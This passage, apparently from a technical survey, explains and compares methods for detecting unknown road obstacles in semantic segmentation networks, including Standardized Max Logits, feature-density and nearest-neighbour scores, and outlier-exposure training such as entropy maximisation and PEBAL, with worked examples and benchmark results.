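Suppose the mean maximum logit is 13 for road, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and 8 for train, with a standard deviation of 2. The network labels a box on the road as road, with a maximum logit of 10, and correctly labels a train as train, with a maximum logit of 7.5. The raw anomaly scores are −10 for the box and −7.5 for the train, so the train ranks as more anomalous. A threshold low enough to catch the box would also flag about 84% of all train pixels, if their maximum logits follow a normal distribution. After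 standardisation, $S$ is $(10-13)/1.5 = -2$ for the box and $(7.5-8)/2 = -0.25$ for the train. The anomaly scores become 2 and 0.25, so the box now ranks as more anomalous.

The method depends on which class the network assigns to the unknown object. If it labelled the box as train with a maximum logit of 8, the box would have a standardised value of zero and look like a typical train, whereas its raw maximum logit would be well below the road's.

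Pixels near a border between two predicted classes tend to have low logits even when nothing unusual is there. **Iterative boundary suppression**, from Jung and colleagues, replaces their values with those of pixels further inside each region. It starts with a band 8 pixels wide along every border. Each pixel at the edge of the band takes the average of the pixels in its 3-by-3 neighbourhood that lie outside the band. The method then narrows the band by one pixel on each side and repeats the averaging. Four rounds cover the whole band.

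**Dilated smoothing.** Isolated pixels elsewhere in the image can still have values unlike those around them. A Gaussian filter replaces each value with a weighted average of its surroundings. The filter has 7 by 7 sampling points and a standard deviation of one sampling step. Its dilation rate is 6, so it samples every sixth pixel and covers a square 37 pixels wide.

Jung and colleagues acknowledge that this smoothing may erase obstacles as small as the noise it removes. Some obstacles in the benchmarks are at most six pixels wide and high. When the filter is centred on a pixel of such an obstacle, only the centre sampling point falls on the obstacle. That point carries about 16% of the total weight, so the other 84% falls on the surrounding road.

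### Results on Fishyscapes and Road Anomaly

In 2021, Jung and colleagues tested the method with DeepLabv3+ on the hidden FS Lost & Found images. Its AP was 31.05%, compared with 1.77% for maximum softmax probability, and its FPR95 was 21.52%, compared with 44.85%. Its AP was higher than that of any earlier method on the leaderboard that neither retrained the segmentation network nor used images of other objects. On FS Static, its AP was 53.11%, compared with 12.88% for maximum softmax probability. A feature-density method with an extra trained network had an AP of 62% on FS Static, but only 4% on the real photographs of FS Lost & Found.

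The improvement was large, but the detector would still have been unusable by itself. Unknown objects cover so few pixels in FS Lost & Found that an FPR95 of 21.52% means about 75 wrongly flagged pixels for every correctly flagged one.

Results on the public images show which steps made the difference. The table gives AP and FPR95 in percent for the 100 validation images of FS Lost & Found and the 60 images of the older Road Anomaly set.

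| Score | FS Lost & Found: AP | FPR95 | Road Anomaly: AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 6.02 | 45.63 | 20.59 | 68.44 |
| Softmax entropy | 13.91 | 44.85 | 22.38 | 68.15 |
| Maximum logit | 18.77 | 38.13 | 24.44 | 64.85 |
| Standardisation only | 27.61 | 15.46 | – | – |
| With boundary suppression | 31.63 | 14.58 | – | – |
| With smoothing | 36.00 | 15.65 | – | – |
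| With both | 36.55 | 14.53 | 25.82 | 49.74 |

Standardisation accounts for nearly all of the drop in FPR95, and smoothing accounts for most of the further rise in AP. Jung and colleagues chose the number of rounds and the dilation rate on these same validation images, which could have inflated the result. The effect is probably small, since AP stayed between 33% and 37% for every setting they tried.

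The two neighbourhood steps work only after standardisation. They lowered AP by 1.5 points and raised FPR95 by 2.6 points when applied to the raw maximum logit. Averaging raw logits across a border mixes values from classes with different ranges, so the result has no clear meaning.

On Road Anomaly, the method's AP was only 1.4 points higher than the maximum logit's, and at 95% recall it flagged half of the normal pixels. Road Anomaly's web photographs differ much more from Cityscapes than the Lost & Found images do, so class means from Cityscapes probably describe them less well. Chan and colleagues saw the same weakness in other methods that rely on Cityscapes statistics.

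The choice of network also matters. Jung and colleagues repeated the test with five other networks, and standardisation gave the best result on each. But its AP on FS Lost & Found ranged from 6% with EfficientPS to 31% with ResNeSt, although the two networks label known classes almost equally well. Good segmentation of known classes therefore does not guarantee that a network's logits will reveal unknown objects.

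They also measured how much flagging unknown pixels damages ordinary label maps. For each score, they took the threshold that caught 95% of the unknown pixels in FS Lost & Found and applied it to the Cityscapes validation images. The mean IoU over the classes, the usual measure of label quality, fell from 80% to 69% with Standardized Max Logits, to 26% with the maximum logit and to 19% with maximum softmax probability.

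The extra computing time is small. On an RTX 3090 graphics card, the network alone took 60.5 milliseconds per image. Standardisation added about 1 millisecond, and all the steps together added 14.5 milliseconds, mostly for boundary suppression. A vehicle at 100 km/h travels about 40 centimetres in 14.5 milliseconds. SynthCP, which re-creates the image and compares it with the original, took 147 milliseconds in total.

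### Their place in papers of 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use these scores as baselines, mainly to show how much a new method adds. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (2025) applies the maximum logit to laser scans. *DriveOSS* (2026) includes the maximum logit and maximum softmax probability in a benchmark for anomalies in 3D driving scenes.

Scores from the class outputs of an unchanged network are far behind current methods on the usual camera tests. *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) lists four methods published in 2025 or 2026 with an AP between 89% and 95% on the obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan, where maximum softmax probability has an AP of 15.7%. Its component results are even worse. At a cut-off of 0.5, Chan and colleagues found that it detected 62 of 388 obstacles and produced 1,503 false components, more than four per image.

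Part of this gap comes from the networks. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) compares its method with maximum softmax probability, maximum logit and Standardized Max Logits on FS Lost & Found. The figures for these three baselines match those that Jung and colleagues published in 2021. Yan and Elger's method also needs no retraining and has an AP of 67%. However, it starts from Mask2Former, a newer network that predicts whole masks, and adds a second large model to check each candidate, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement comes from a better score. *Prior2Former* (2025) applies the standardisation to Mask2Former's logits, which gives a fairer baseline.

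Standardisation does not always help. In Yan and Elger's results for the public obstacle images of SegmentMeIfYouCan, Standardized Max Logits has an AP of 19% and an FPR95 of 91%, compared with 43% and 4% for maximum softmax probability. It also does worse on the public images of the unknown-object track. The first set has only 30 images and the second only ten, and the figures for the two scores may come from different networks. Still, together with the small gain on Road Anomaly, these results suggest that the advantage Jung and colleagues found on streets like those in Cityscapes may not carry over to other roads.

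More recent methods have also improved on these scores for road obstacles without retraining. Varghese, Hueger and Maag (2026), in *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation*, use SAM 2, a large pretrained segmentation model, to outline the road and flag what does not fit, and a second model to estimate depth, which helps discard flat markings. On *RoadObstacle21*, the method reaches an AP of 51% and an FPR95 of 3.8%, both far better than maximum softmax probability. On *RoadAnomaly21*, where unknown objects can be anywhere in the image, its AP is only 15%, about half that of the softmax score. Running two large models also adds to the computing load on a vehicle.

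### When to use them

These scores remain a reasonable choice when a team cannot change the network, for example because a supplier delivers it as a finished product. If the supplier exposes only the probabilities, entropy is a better option than maximum softmax probability, which it beat on both sets in the table above. If the logits are available, the maximum logit is better still, and energy will usually give a similar ranking. In addition to the logits, Standardized Max Logits requires the training images, or at least a large sample from the same cameras and streets. It is worth trying where the vehicle will drive on roads like those in training.

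A simple score can also be one part of a larger system. Mu and colleagues compute one minus the highest class probability at each pixel and use this score to direct a small trained branch towards suspicious regions. The branch then classifies these regions as obstacles or not, so many false positives in the first score are acceptable.

Scores that take little computation are a useful check on a new method, provided that both use the same network. If an elaborate method barely beats the maximum logit on that network, its extra training or computation is hard to justify.

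Scores of this kind cannot recover information that the network's last linear layer removes. That layer reduces a long feature vector to 19 logits, so two very different feature vectors can have the same logits. A box whose features are unlike anything in training can therefore get the same score as ordinary road, however the score combines the logits. Detecting the difference requires the feature vectors.

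## Scores from feature density and distance

To use the feature vectors directly, an engineer runs the trained network over its training images once and records the vectors it produces. Each new pixel's anomaly score then measures how far its vector lies from the recorded ones, or how rare such vectors were in training. This method requires the training images and access to the network's inner layers, but no pictures of unknown objects.

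### Mahalanobis distance

A compact summary of the recorded vectors consists of a mean for each class and a measure of the scatter around it. Let $\mu_c$ be the mean feature vector of class $c$, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of every feature and the extent to which pairs of features vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance between a pixel's vector $z$ and class $c$ is

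$$d_c^2(z) = (z-\mu_c)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c),$$

and the anomaly score is the distance to the nearest class, $\min_c d_c^2(z)$.

Suppose a network has only two features, which vary independently on road pixels, with variances of 4 and 0.25. A pixel on the cardboard box is closer to road than to any other class, but both its features lie 2 above the road mean. Because the features are uncorrelated, the formula simply divides each squared offset by the variance of that feature:

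$$d^2 = \frac{2^2}{4} + \frac{2^2}{0.25} = 1 + 16 = 17.$$

Suppose two uncorrelated road features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A pixel offset from the mean by (2, 2) is one standard deviation away in the first feature and four in the second, so its squared Mahalanobis distance is 1 + 16 = 17, nearly all of it from the second feature. A pixel offset by (4, 0) is farther from the mean in Euclidean distance, at 4 compared with 2.8, but its squared Mahalanobis distance is only 4. If road features follow a Gaussian distribution, about one road pixel in seven has a squared Mahalanobis distance above 4, and about one in 5,000 has one above 17.

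The scale of the score depends on the number of features. For Gaussian features, the average squared distance of an ordinary pixel equals the number of features, so a typical road pixel in a network with 256 features would score about 256. An engineer therefore has to compare a new score with the scores from the training images.

### Class-wise Gaussian density

Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), the method that Mukhoti and colleagues applied to segmentation, turns these distances into a feature density. It fits one Gaussian to each class, with its own covariance matrix $\Sigma_c$, and adds the densities up, weighted by the share $p(c)$ of training pixels in each class:

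$$p(z) = \sum_c p(c)\, \mathcal{N}(z;\, \mu_c, \Sigma_c).$$

The anomaly score is $-\log p(z)$. For a single class and $D$ features, the Gaussian contributes

$$-\log \mathcal{N}(z;\, \mu_c, \Sigma_c) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_c^2(z) + \tfrac{1}{2} \log \det \Sigma_c + \tfrac{D}{2} \log 2\pi.$$

The first term is half the squared Mahalanobis distance, calculated with the covariance of that class. The second term raises the scores of widely scattered classes, because the same number of training pixels spreads over a larger region. The weight $p(c)$ also raises the scores of rare classes. If a class has a hundredth as many pixels as road, its pixels score 4.6 higher than road pixels at the same distance and with the same scatter. An ordinary train therefore gets a somewhat higher anomaly score because trains are rare.

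Mukhoti and colleagues also tested whether each image position needs its own Gaussians, since a car near the edge might have different features from one in the middle. They compared class means at pairs of distant pixels and found that means of the same class were much closer together than means of different classes. One mean and one covariance matrix per class are therefore enough for the whole image.

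### Learned embedding density

A single Gaussian may describe a class poorly. Buildings, for example, include brick walls, glass fronts and shop windows, whose features could form several separate clusters. Blum and colleagues let a second network learn the shape of the distribution, without class labels. This network, a normalising flow, is an invertible function $g$ that converts each feature vector $z$ into another vector $\eta$ of the same length. Training adjusts $g$ until the converted vectors follow a standard Gaussian, and the density of the original vector is then

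$$\log p(z) = \log \mathcal{N}(\eta;\, 0, I) + \log \left| \det \frac{dg}{dz} \right|, \qquad \eta = g(z).$$

The determinant corrects for how $g$ stretches feature space. Where $g$ spreads a small region over a large one, the small region must have held many training vectors, so its density is high. If the features followed a single Gaussian, the score would amount to the Mahalanobis distance.

Blum and colleagues trained a flow with 32 invertible steps on about 22 million feature vectors from Cityscapes images. They also trained separate flows on several layers of the segmentation network. Because raw densities have very different scales across layers, Blum and colleagues subtracted each layer's training average before combining the scores. One version takes the lowest score across the layers, so it flags a pixel only if it looks unusual in every layer. Another takes a weighted average,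 but needs some images with unknown objects to set the weights.

### Nearest neighbours

It is also possible to skip the summary and keep the training vectors themselves. If $r_1, \dots, r_k$ are the $k$ stored vectors closest to $z$, the score is their average distance:

$$s_{\text{NN}}(z) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lVert z - r_i \rVert.$$

This works for clusters of any shape, but it takes more storage and search time because the method must store the whole library and compare every vector in a new image with it. The table lists the storage each score needs for 19 classes and feature vectors of 256 numbers, at four bytes per number.

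| Score | What the vehicle stores | Memory | Multiplications per feature vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, one shared covariance | 19 means, 1 matrix | 0.3 MB | about 70,000 |
| DDU | 19 means, 19 matrices | 5 MB | about 1.2 million |
| Learned embedding density | weights of the flow | depends on the flow, not on the number of images | one pass through the flow |
| Nearest neighbours | 100,000 vectors | 102 MB | about 26 million |

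Storing all 22 million Cityscapes vectors would take about 22 GB, so nearest-neighbour methods use a sample. Approximate search can also reduce the number of comparisons. Longer feature vectors require more memory and computation for all these methods. With 2,048 features instead of 256, the DDU matrices grow from 5 MB to about 320 MB.

### Feature collapse

These scores all rely on unknown objects having unusual features, but ordinary training does not ensure this. Training only encourages features that help distinguish the 19 classes, so the network may learn to ignore everything else about an object. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2021) explains that the features of an unknown input can then coincide with those of a known class, a problem called feature collapse.

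In the worked example, suppose the second feature had responded to the texture of the cardboard. A different network, trained on the same images, might find that it can separate road from sidewalk without texture and discard it. The same box might then have an offset of only (0.1, 0.05) from the road mean:

$$d^2 = \frac{0.1^2}{4} + \frac{0.05^2}{0.25} = 0.0025 + 0.01 = 0.0125.$$

The box now lies closer to the mean than almost any real piece of road. A larger library of training vectors or a more flexible density model would not help, because the box's features hardly differ from those of road.

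For this to happen, the difference between box and road has to shrink relative to the ordinary variation among road pixels. If a layer only multiplied the second feature by 0.01 at every pixel, the feature's standard deviation would shrink by the same factor, and the squared distance would still be 17. Common network units that set every negative value to zero can shrink the relative difference, because they make inputs of −1 and −50 identical.

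Collapse is hard to diagnose from a missed object alone. Blum and colleagues plotted one failure in which the unknown object's vectors lay close to those of known pixels. They could not tell whether the network had merged the two or whether the flow was too inflexible to assign low density to the gaps between known features.

### Keeping distances within bounds

The usual remedy restricts the network while it is being trained. For any two inputs $x$ and $x'$, the distance between their features should stay within fixed multiples of the distance between the inputs:

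$$L_1 \lVert x - x' \rVert \;\le\; \lVert f(x) - f(x') \rVert \;\le\; L_2 \lVert x - x' \rVert.$$

The lower bound prevents collapse, since two different inputs must have different features. The upper bound prevents a tiny change in the image from causing a large change in the features.

Residual connections and spectral normalisation together can provide both bounds. A layer with a residual connection adds its result to its input, so that $f(x) = x + g(x)$. Spectral normalisation divides the weights inside $g$ by the largest factor by which they can stretch any vector, and so limits how fast $g$ can change. If this limit is a number $c$ below one, then

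$$(1-c)\, \lVert x - x' \rVert \;\le\; \lVert f(x) - f(x') \rVert \;\le\; (1+c)\, \lVert x - x' \rVert.$$

With $c = 0.5$, two inputs 10 apart end up between 5 and 15 apart. Without the residual connection, spectral normalisation would provide only the upper bound, and $g$ could still map every input to the same point.

The guarantee becomes very weak over many layers because the bounds multiply. ResNet-50, a common image network, has 16 residual blocks. Even if every block satisfied the formula with $c = 0.5$, the lower bound for the whole stack would be $0.5^{16}$, or about 1/65,000 of the original distance. Segmentation networks also compress their input. A patch of 100 by 100 pixels has 30,000 colour values, and no smooth function can map those to a few hundred features and preserve all the distances between patches.

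Distance between images also does not measure what matters on a road. Suppose a cloud moves away and every pixel of a 1920 by 1080 grey image becomes 5 levels brighter. The Euclidean distance from the original image is then almost three times what it would be if a box had appeared instead, covering 2,500 pixels and differing from the asphalt by 50 levels. A network that preserved these distances would treat the change in brightness as larger than the appearance of the box. Postels and colleagues likewise doubt that such distances are meaningful for images. In their tests on rotated handwritten digits, strengthening the restriction did not reliably make the uncertainty of DDU and two similar methods a better guide to the network's accuracy.

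Other remedies directly make the network retain information, for example by adding a branch that must reconstruct the input from the features. Reconstruction is more demanding than labelling and may make the features keep details irrelevant to obstacles, such as the exact shade of the asphalt.

### What the segmentation test of DDU measured

Mukhoti and colleagues tested DDU on Pascal VOC photographs. It took 264 milliseconds per image, compared with 1,577 for five dropout passes and 876 for a three-network ensemble. DDU was also slightly faster than the plain network despite doing extra work, presumably because of how the researchers ran or timed the code. The density calculation added too little time to notice.

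DDU did better than softmax entropy, dropout and the ensemble at most thresholds on three measures: how often confident pixels had the right label, how often wrongly labelled pixels got a high uncertainty, and how often confidence and correctness agreed overall. However, dropout used only five passes and the ensemble only three networks. Both might have done better with more, but they would have needed even more computation.

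The experiment contained no road obstacles, and Pascal VOC is poorly suited to testing unknown objects. It has 20 object classes, and annotators label everything else as background, which the network also learns as a class. A crate in one of these photographs therefore belongs to a known class. The test shows that DDU can find wrong labels in photographs like those in training, which is a different task from detecting unknown objects on a road.

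It also provides little evidence about spectral normalisation. The training settings do not include it, and the plain network and DDU have the same mean IoU, 78.53%. Both scores probably came from the same ordinary network, in which only ResNet-101's residual connections limit feature collapse.

### Early results on obstacles

Blum and colleagues tested feature scores on road scenes in 2019. They used the two fixed Fishyscapes sets and FS Web, which is made by pasting newly downloaded objects into Cityscapes images and changes every three months.

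| Score | FS Lost & Found: AP | FPR95 | FS Static: AP | FPR95 | FS Web, March: AP | FS Web, June: AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 1.8 | 44.8 | 12.9 | 39.8 | 17.7 | 17.8 |
| Nearest neighbours | 3.5 | 30.0 | 44.0 | 20.2 | 50.4 | 36.5 |
| Flow, one layer | 3.0 | 32.9 | 40.9 | 21.3 | 61.2 | 30.4 |
| Flow, lowest score over layers | 4.3 | 47.2 | 62.1 | 17.4 | 78.9 | 41.9 |
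| Flow, weighted layers | 4.7 | 24.4 | 57.2 | 13.4 | 73.2 | 40.4 |

The feature scores perform far better than softmax confidence on pasted objects, but their AP on the real obstacles of FS Lost & Found is only 3.0% to 4.7%. Part of the difference arises because the objects in FS Lost & Found are usually very small. Blum and colleagues also point to its housing areas, industrial sites and big car parks, which look different from the streets in Cityscapes. Ordinary surroundings can therefore have rare features too.

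Judging by the two FS Web columns, another reason seems to be that the density scores responded partly to the look of the pasted pixels, which no obstacle on a real road shares. Between March and June, the organisers improved the pasting by changing the colour adjustment and adding motion blur, depth blur and glow effects. The AP of every flow score fell by almost half or more, while that of softmax confidence did not change. The objects were also different in June, but a harder set would probably have lowered the AP of softmax confidence as well.

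Results also depended heavily on the layer used. On the validation images of FS Lost & Found, the AP of nearest neighbours ranged from 1.0% to 3.8% across five layers. The flow had an AP of only 0.2% on the layer where nearest neighbours did best. Even these methods needed labelled images of unknown objects, which the researchers used to choose a layer.

### Poor calibration under domain shift

A score may also be high on ordinary objects in unfamiliar light, even when the network labels them correctly. Postels and colleagues tested DDU and several related methods for this problem. They call these methods deterministic because each runs a single network once with fixed weights. They measured calibration, meaning how well a score separates wrong labels from right ones, mainly by the probability that a wrongly labelled pixel has higher uncertainty than a correctly labelled one. Random guessing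 would give 0.5.

In the first experiment, segmentation networks were trained on Cityscapes and tested on copies of its images with added noise, blur and other damage. The second experiment used the CARLA driving simulator. Networks were trained on midday scenes, then tested as the sun was gradually lowered or the rain increased. The table gives averages over five training runs.

| Uncertainty score | Damaged Cityscapes images | CARLA, changing light and rain |
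|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| Dropout | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Ensemble | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| DDU | 0.731 | 0.467 |
| MIR | 0.729 | 0.744 |

MIR, like DDU, fits Gaussians to the features, but it trains the network to reconstruct its input. Both methods were clearly worse than softmax entropy, and in CARLA the DDU score was slightly worse than guessing. Their networks labelled undamaged images about as well as the others, so a failure to learn the classes does not explain the result.

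SNGP also uses spectral normalisation, but it derives uncertainty from the predictions of a modified last layer. Postels and colleagues write that SNGP consistently beats softmax entropy, although it performs slightly worse in their CARLA results. Dropout also performed worse than softmax entropy on CARLA. The evidence against scores that rely on feature density alone is much stronger than the evidence for any particular replacement.

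Their explanation is that features contain information unrelated to whether the label is correct. At dusk, a road can produce features that are rare in the training data, even though the network still labels it correctly as road. A density-based anomaly score then rises over the whole road surface.

*The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations* (Postels, Blum and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper with the same lead author, reported more encouraging results. Density in deep layers tracked the accuracy of image classifiers about as well as ensembles did, even without measures against collapse. However, forcing a network to keep more information improved the detection of unfamiliar inputs but made the score less informative about inputs close to the training data. Tuning a network only to find unknown objects may therefore cause more false alarms on familiar ones.

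Real drives show a similar pattern. *Mitigating Distributional Shift in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation from Unlabelled Data* (2024) tested a network trained on Cityscapes in London, the New Forest and Scotland, which differ increasingly from the training data. Feature-based methods got worse at finding the network's errors, with the area under the precision-recall curve falling by 5.4% from London to the New Forest and then by 27.3% from the New Forest to Scotland. Ensembles and similar methods improved on average between London and the New Forest, but a ten-network ensemble also got much worse in Scotland.

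This criticism concerns how well a score predicts wrong labels. A score that does this badly can still find unknown objects, and Postels and colleagues accept that deterministic methods often find them well. For a vehicle, though, a high anomaly score on correctly labelled asphalt is a potential false alarm, and density scores also drop on unfamiliar road surfaces.

Singh and Principe (2022), in *Quantifying Model Uncertainty for Semantic Segmentation using Operators in the RKHS*, tried to extract more information from the density by measuring how sharply it changes around a pixel's vector. They also compared their maps with the network's labelling errors on street scenes, so their work doesn't show whether the method detects unknown objects.

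### Nearest neighbours with stronger features

The early scores might have failed because of the features they used rather than because they measured distance. Galesso, Argus and Brox tested this in *Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022) by applying the same nearest-neighbour score to four kinds of network. Two were convolutional networks, which build features from small neighbourhoods. The other two were transformers, in which each image patch draws on other patches according to how similar their vectors are.

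The distance score is the average distance to the nearest three of 100,000 stored training vectors. Training used no unknown objects. The combined score is the sum of the distance and the energy score after both are scaled to a common range. The table gives AP in percent.

| Network | Road Anomaly: energy | Distance | Combined | StreetHazards: energy | Distance | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
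| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 28.6 | 27.8 | 33.6 | 23.9 | 15.3 | 25.1 |
| ConvNeXt-T (convolutional) | 40.0 | 40.9 | 46.7 | 15.8 | 20.3 | 26.6 |
| MiT-B2 (transformer) | 69.6 | 72.6 | 77.9 | 16.1 | 37.3 | 37.4 |
| ViT-S (transformer) | 56.4 | 79.5 | 79.8 | 18.2 | 45.7 | 43.9 |

With ResNet-50, distance was no better than energy, which fits the weak results of 2019, but with ViT-S it raised AP by 23 points on Road Anomaly and by more than 27 on StreetHazards. Much of the improvement on Road Anomaly also came from the network, since the AP of energy alone rose from 29% with ResNet-50 to 56% with ViT-S and 70% with MiT-B2. On the simulated images of StreetHazards, the transformers did not improve the results for energy, so the gain came from the distances.

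On the hidden test images of FS Lost & Found, the combined score with a larger transformer reached an AP of 62.2% and an FPR95 of 8.9%. The 2019 nearest-neighbour score had an AP of 3.5% on the same benchmark. On *RoadAnomaly21*, the combined score had an AP of 88.9%, the highest in a comparison that included methods trained on examples of unknown objects. One of those methods, DenseHybrid, had a lower FPR95 of 9.8%, compared with 11.4% for the combined score.

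Density scores do not always do worse than distance scores. In the same FS Lost & Found comparison, GMMSeg, which builds Gaussian mixtures into the segmentation network, had an AP of 55.6% and a lower FPR95 of 6.6%. Results from a simple density model fitted to an already trained network are therefore a poor guide to how well density scores can work when the network learns its features and their distribution together.

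Galesso and colleagues investigated why transformer features work so well. Distances are usually less informative when vectors have many components. If the components were 384 independent random numbers, the distances between pairs of vectors would typically vary by less than 4% around their average, so the nearest neighbour would be hardly nearer than any other vector. Real features are not independent, and the measured distances still separated known from unknown pixels. Reducing the number of components nevertheless helped ConvNeXt a great deal, while ViT-S did best with all 384.

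Transformers produce useful distances partly because they divide their features into groups, called heads, that each process the image separately. With the vector length fixed at 384, using too few groups made detection much worse in both ViT-S and ConvNeXt. ViT-S did best with its default number of heads, and ConvNeXt improved when Galesso and colleagues divided its features into three groups. They also suspect that transformer distances are useful because transformers compare vectors by similarity when processing an image, but they consider this hard to prove.

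Using the vectors that the transformer compares internally, rather than the ordinary outputs of the same blocks, raised AP by roughly 20% in ViT and 55% in MiT. Detection performance also varied greatly during training and tended to peak before the network had finished learning its classes. Selecting the version that labels those classes best, as Galesso and colleagues did, may therefore miss one that detects unknown objects better.

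### Small obstacles and large libraries

Transformers of this kind usually produce one vector for each patch of 16 by 16 pixels. The smallest obstacle in *RoadObstacle21* would fill only about 7% of such a patch, so the vector would mostly describe road. Galesso and colleagues report that their method is weak on very small objects and attribute this to the coarse features. A detector can therefore miss a distant obstacle even if the network's features would clearly distinguish it at close range.

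Search time limits how small the patches and how large the library can be. An image of 1280 by 720 pixels has 3,600 patches, and comparing each with 100,000 stored vectors of length 384 takes about 140 billion multiplications. Smaller patches would help with small objects, but halving the patch width quadruples the number of searches. A larger library also improves detection. Galesso and colleagues still saw gains at a million vectors, but the search was unattractively slow by then. How they picked the stored vectors made little difference once there were enough of them.

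PixOOD, a method from 2024, avoids the large library by learning a limited set of representative vectors for each class. The vehicle then makes far fewer comparisons, but the representatives must cover unusual members of every class, or those members will look like unknown objects.

*Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) questions whether a detector needs an accurate density. It argues for comparing how likely a feature vector is under the known classes with how likely it is under a model of unknown objects. The detector then only has to tell the two apart, so it is less sensitive to errors in either density when vectors are long. Hybrid scores of this kind need examples to stand in for the unknown objects, a requirement that methods based purely on distance and density were designed to avoid.

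## Training with examples of unknown objects

A network can be trained to detect unknown objects by using auxiliary outliers. These are objects from other image collections, such as clocks, laptops and dining tables, that serve as examples of what lies outside the known classes. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced the technique in 2018 for classifiers of whole images and called it outlier exposure. No collection contains every object that could end up on a road, so the technique works only if a network trained to detect some unknown objects also detects others that were not in its training data.

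### Entropy maximisation

Softmax entropy fails as an anomaly score when the network assigns a high probability to one class for an object absent from its training data, such as a box. In *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2020) therefore trained a network to produce high softmax entropy on foreign objects.

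The outliers came from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with outlined objects. Removing every image that contained a Cityscapes class, such as a person or a car, and every image with a side shorter than 480 pixels left 46,751. Each pass through the 2,975 Cityscapes training images also included 297 of these photographs, drawn at random.

The loss has two parts. For a Cityscapes pixel of class $y$, it is the usual $\ell_{in} = -\log p_y$, which rewards a high probability for the correct class. For an outlier pixel, it is

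$$\ell_{out} = -\frac{1}{19}\sum_{c=1}^{19}\log p_c.$$

The total is a weighted sum of the two averages, with $\lambda = 0.9$ for their main network:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,\bar{\ell}_{in} + \lambda\,\bar{\ell}_{out}.$$

The outlier loss is lowest, at 2.94, when all 19 classes have the same probability, about 5.3% each. This uniform output also has the highest possible entropy, $\log 19 = 2.94$. An output that assigns 99% probability to one class and spreads the rest evenly has an entropy of about 0.08 and an outlier loss of 7.10.

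Maximising the entropy directly would have the same optimum but would correct confident mistakes more slowly. The gradient of $\ell_{out}$ with respect to a logit is $p_c - 1/19$. At the cardboard box pixel from the worked example, where the predicted probability of road is 97%, the gradient for the road logit is 0.92. The gradient of the entropy there has magnitude only 0.12, and it shrinks towards zero as the network becomes more certain.

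After four passes, the AP of the entropy score on the 1,203 Lost and Found test images rose from 46% to 76%, and FPR95 fell from 35% to 9%. The median entropy of obstacle pixels rose from 29% to 59% of the maximum, while that of road pixels stayed at 1% to 2%. The mean IoU on the Cityscapes validation images fell from 90% to 89%. For DualGCNNet, a weaker network, AP rose less, from 36% to 51%, and mean IoU fell more, from 80% to 76%.

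On *RoadObstacle21*, entropy maximisation reached an AP of 85.1%, compared with 15.7% for maximum softmax probability, and led the benchmark's 2021 results. Chan and colleagues also trained a small classifier to discard falsely detected regions afterwards.

### PEBAL

The retrained network also gave high entropy to some trees and bushes. *Pixel-wise Energy-biased Abstention Learning for Anomaly Segmentation on Complex Urban Driving Scenes* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2021) attributes such errors to using uncertainty as the training target, since ordinary objects can be hard to classify too. The paper also objects that whole COCO photographs show the network outliers without any street around them. Its method, PEBAL, cuts objects out of COCO photographs and pastes them into Cityscapes images, so known and unknown pixels appear side by side.

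PEBAL adds a twentieth output with which the network can abstain. For a pixel of known class $y$, the abstention loss is

$$\ell_{abs} = -\log\left(p_y + \frac{p_{20}}{a}\right), \qquad a = E^2,$$

where $E$ is the energy computed from the 19 known classes. (The published formula has logits in place of the probabilities, but a logit can be negative, and its logarithm is then undefined.) Abstaining earns partial credit, and the penalty $a$ determines how much. At an energy of −12, typical of a familiar pixel, $a$ is 144 and abstaining earns almost nothing. At −6, $a$ is 36 and abstaining earns four times as much. Earlier abstention methods used one fixed penalty for all inputs.

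A second loss keeps the energies of known and pasted pixels apart:

$$\ell_{known} = \max(0,\, E + 12)^2, \qquad \ell_{pasted} = \max(0,\, -6 - E)^2.$$

The box pixel had an energy of −10.03. If the box were a pasted object, the loss would be $(-6 + 10.03)^2$, or about 16, and training would raise the energy until it reached −6. This loss constrains the overall level of the logits, which the usual training loss does not. Two smaller terms make the energies of neighbouring pixels more similar and keep the energy values small. The final anomaly score is the smoothed energy, computed without the abstention output.

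On the Lost and Found test images, PEBAL had an AP of 78.3% and an FPR95 of 0.8%. Tian and colleagues measured 71.2% and 6.0% for entropy maximisation, but its developers reported an AP of 76%, so PEBAL's gain in AP could be from two to seven points. Energy training alone reached an AP of 70.2%, and abstention with a fixed penalty reached 72.7%. Combining them gave 77.2%, which suggests that they complement each other.

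PEBAL retrains only the last block of the network, or 1.3 million parameters instead of 137 million. Tian and colleagues reported that mean IoU fell by 0.2 to 0.7 points. *Residual Pattern Learning for Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2022) reports a drop of 1.27 points on the Cityscapes test images, compared with 0.95 for entropy maximisation. Retraining fewer parameters therefore did not clearly preserve accuracy on the ordinary labels.

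The method also failed badly outside the streets it was tuned on. On *RoadObstacle21* its AP was 5.0%, lower than that of maximum softmax probability.

### DenseHybrid

PEBAL trains an abstention output but leaves it out of the anomaly score. *DenseHybrid* (Grcić, Bevandić and Šegvić, 2022) combines a similar output with the energy. It argues that a known-or-unknown classifier and a density model fail in different ways. The classifier is unreliable for anomalies unlike any outlier in its training data, while a density model tends to spread probability too widely and so rates some unknown inputs as common.

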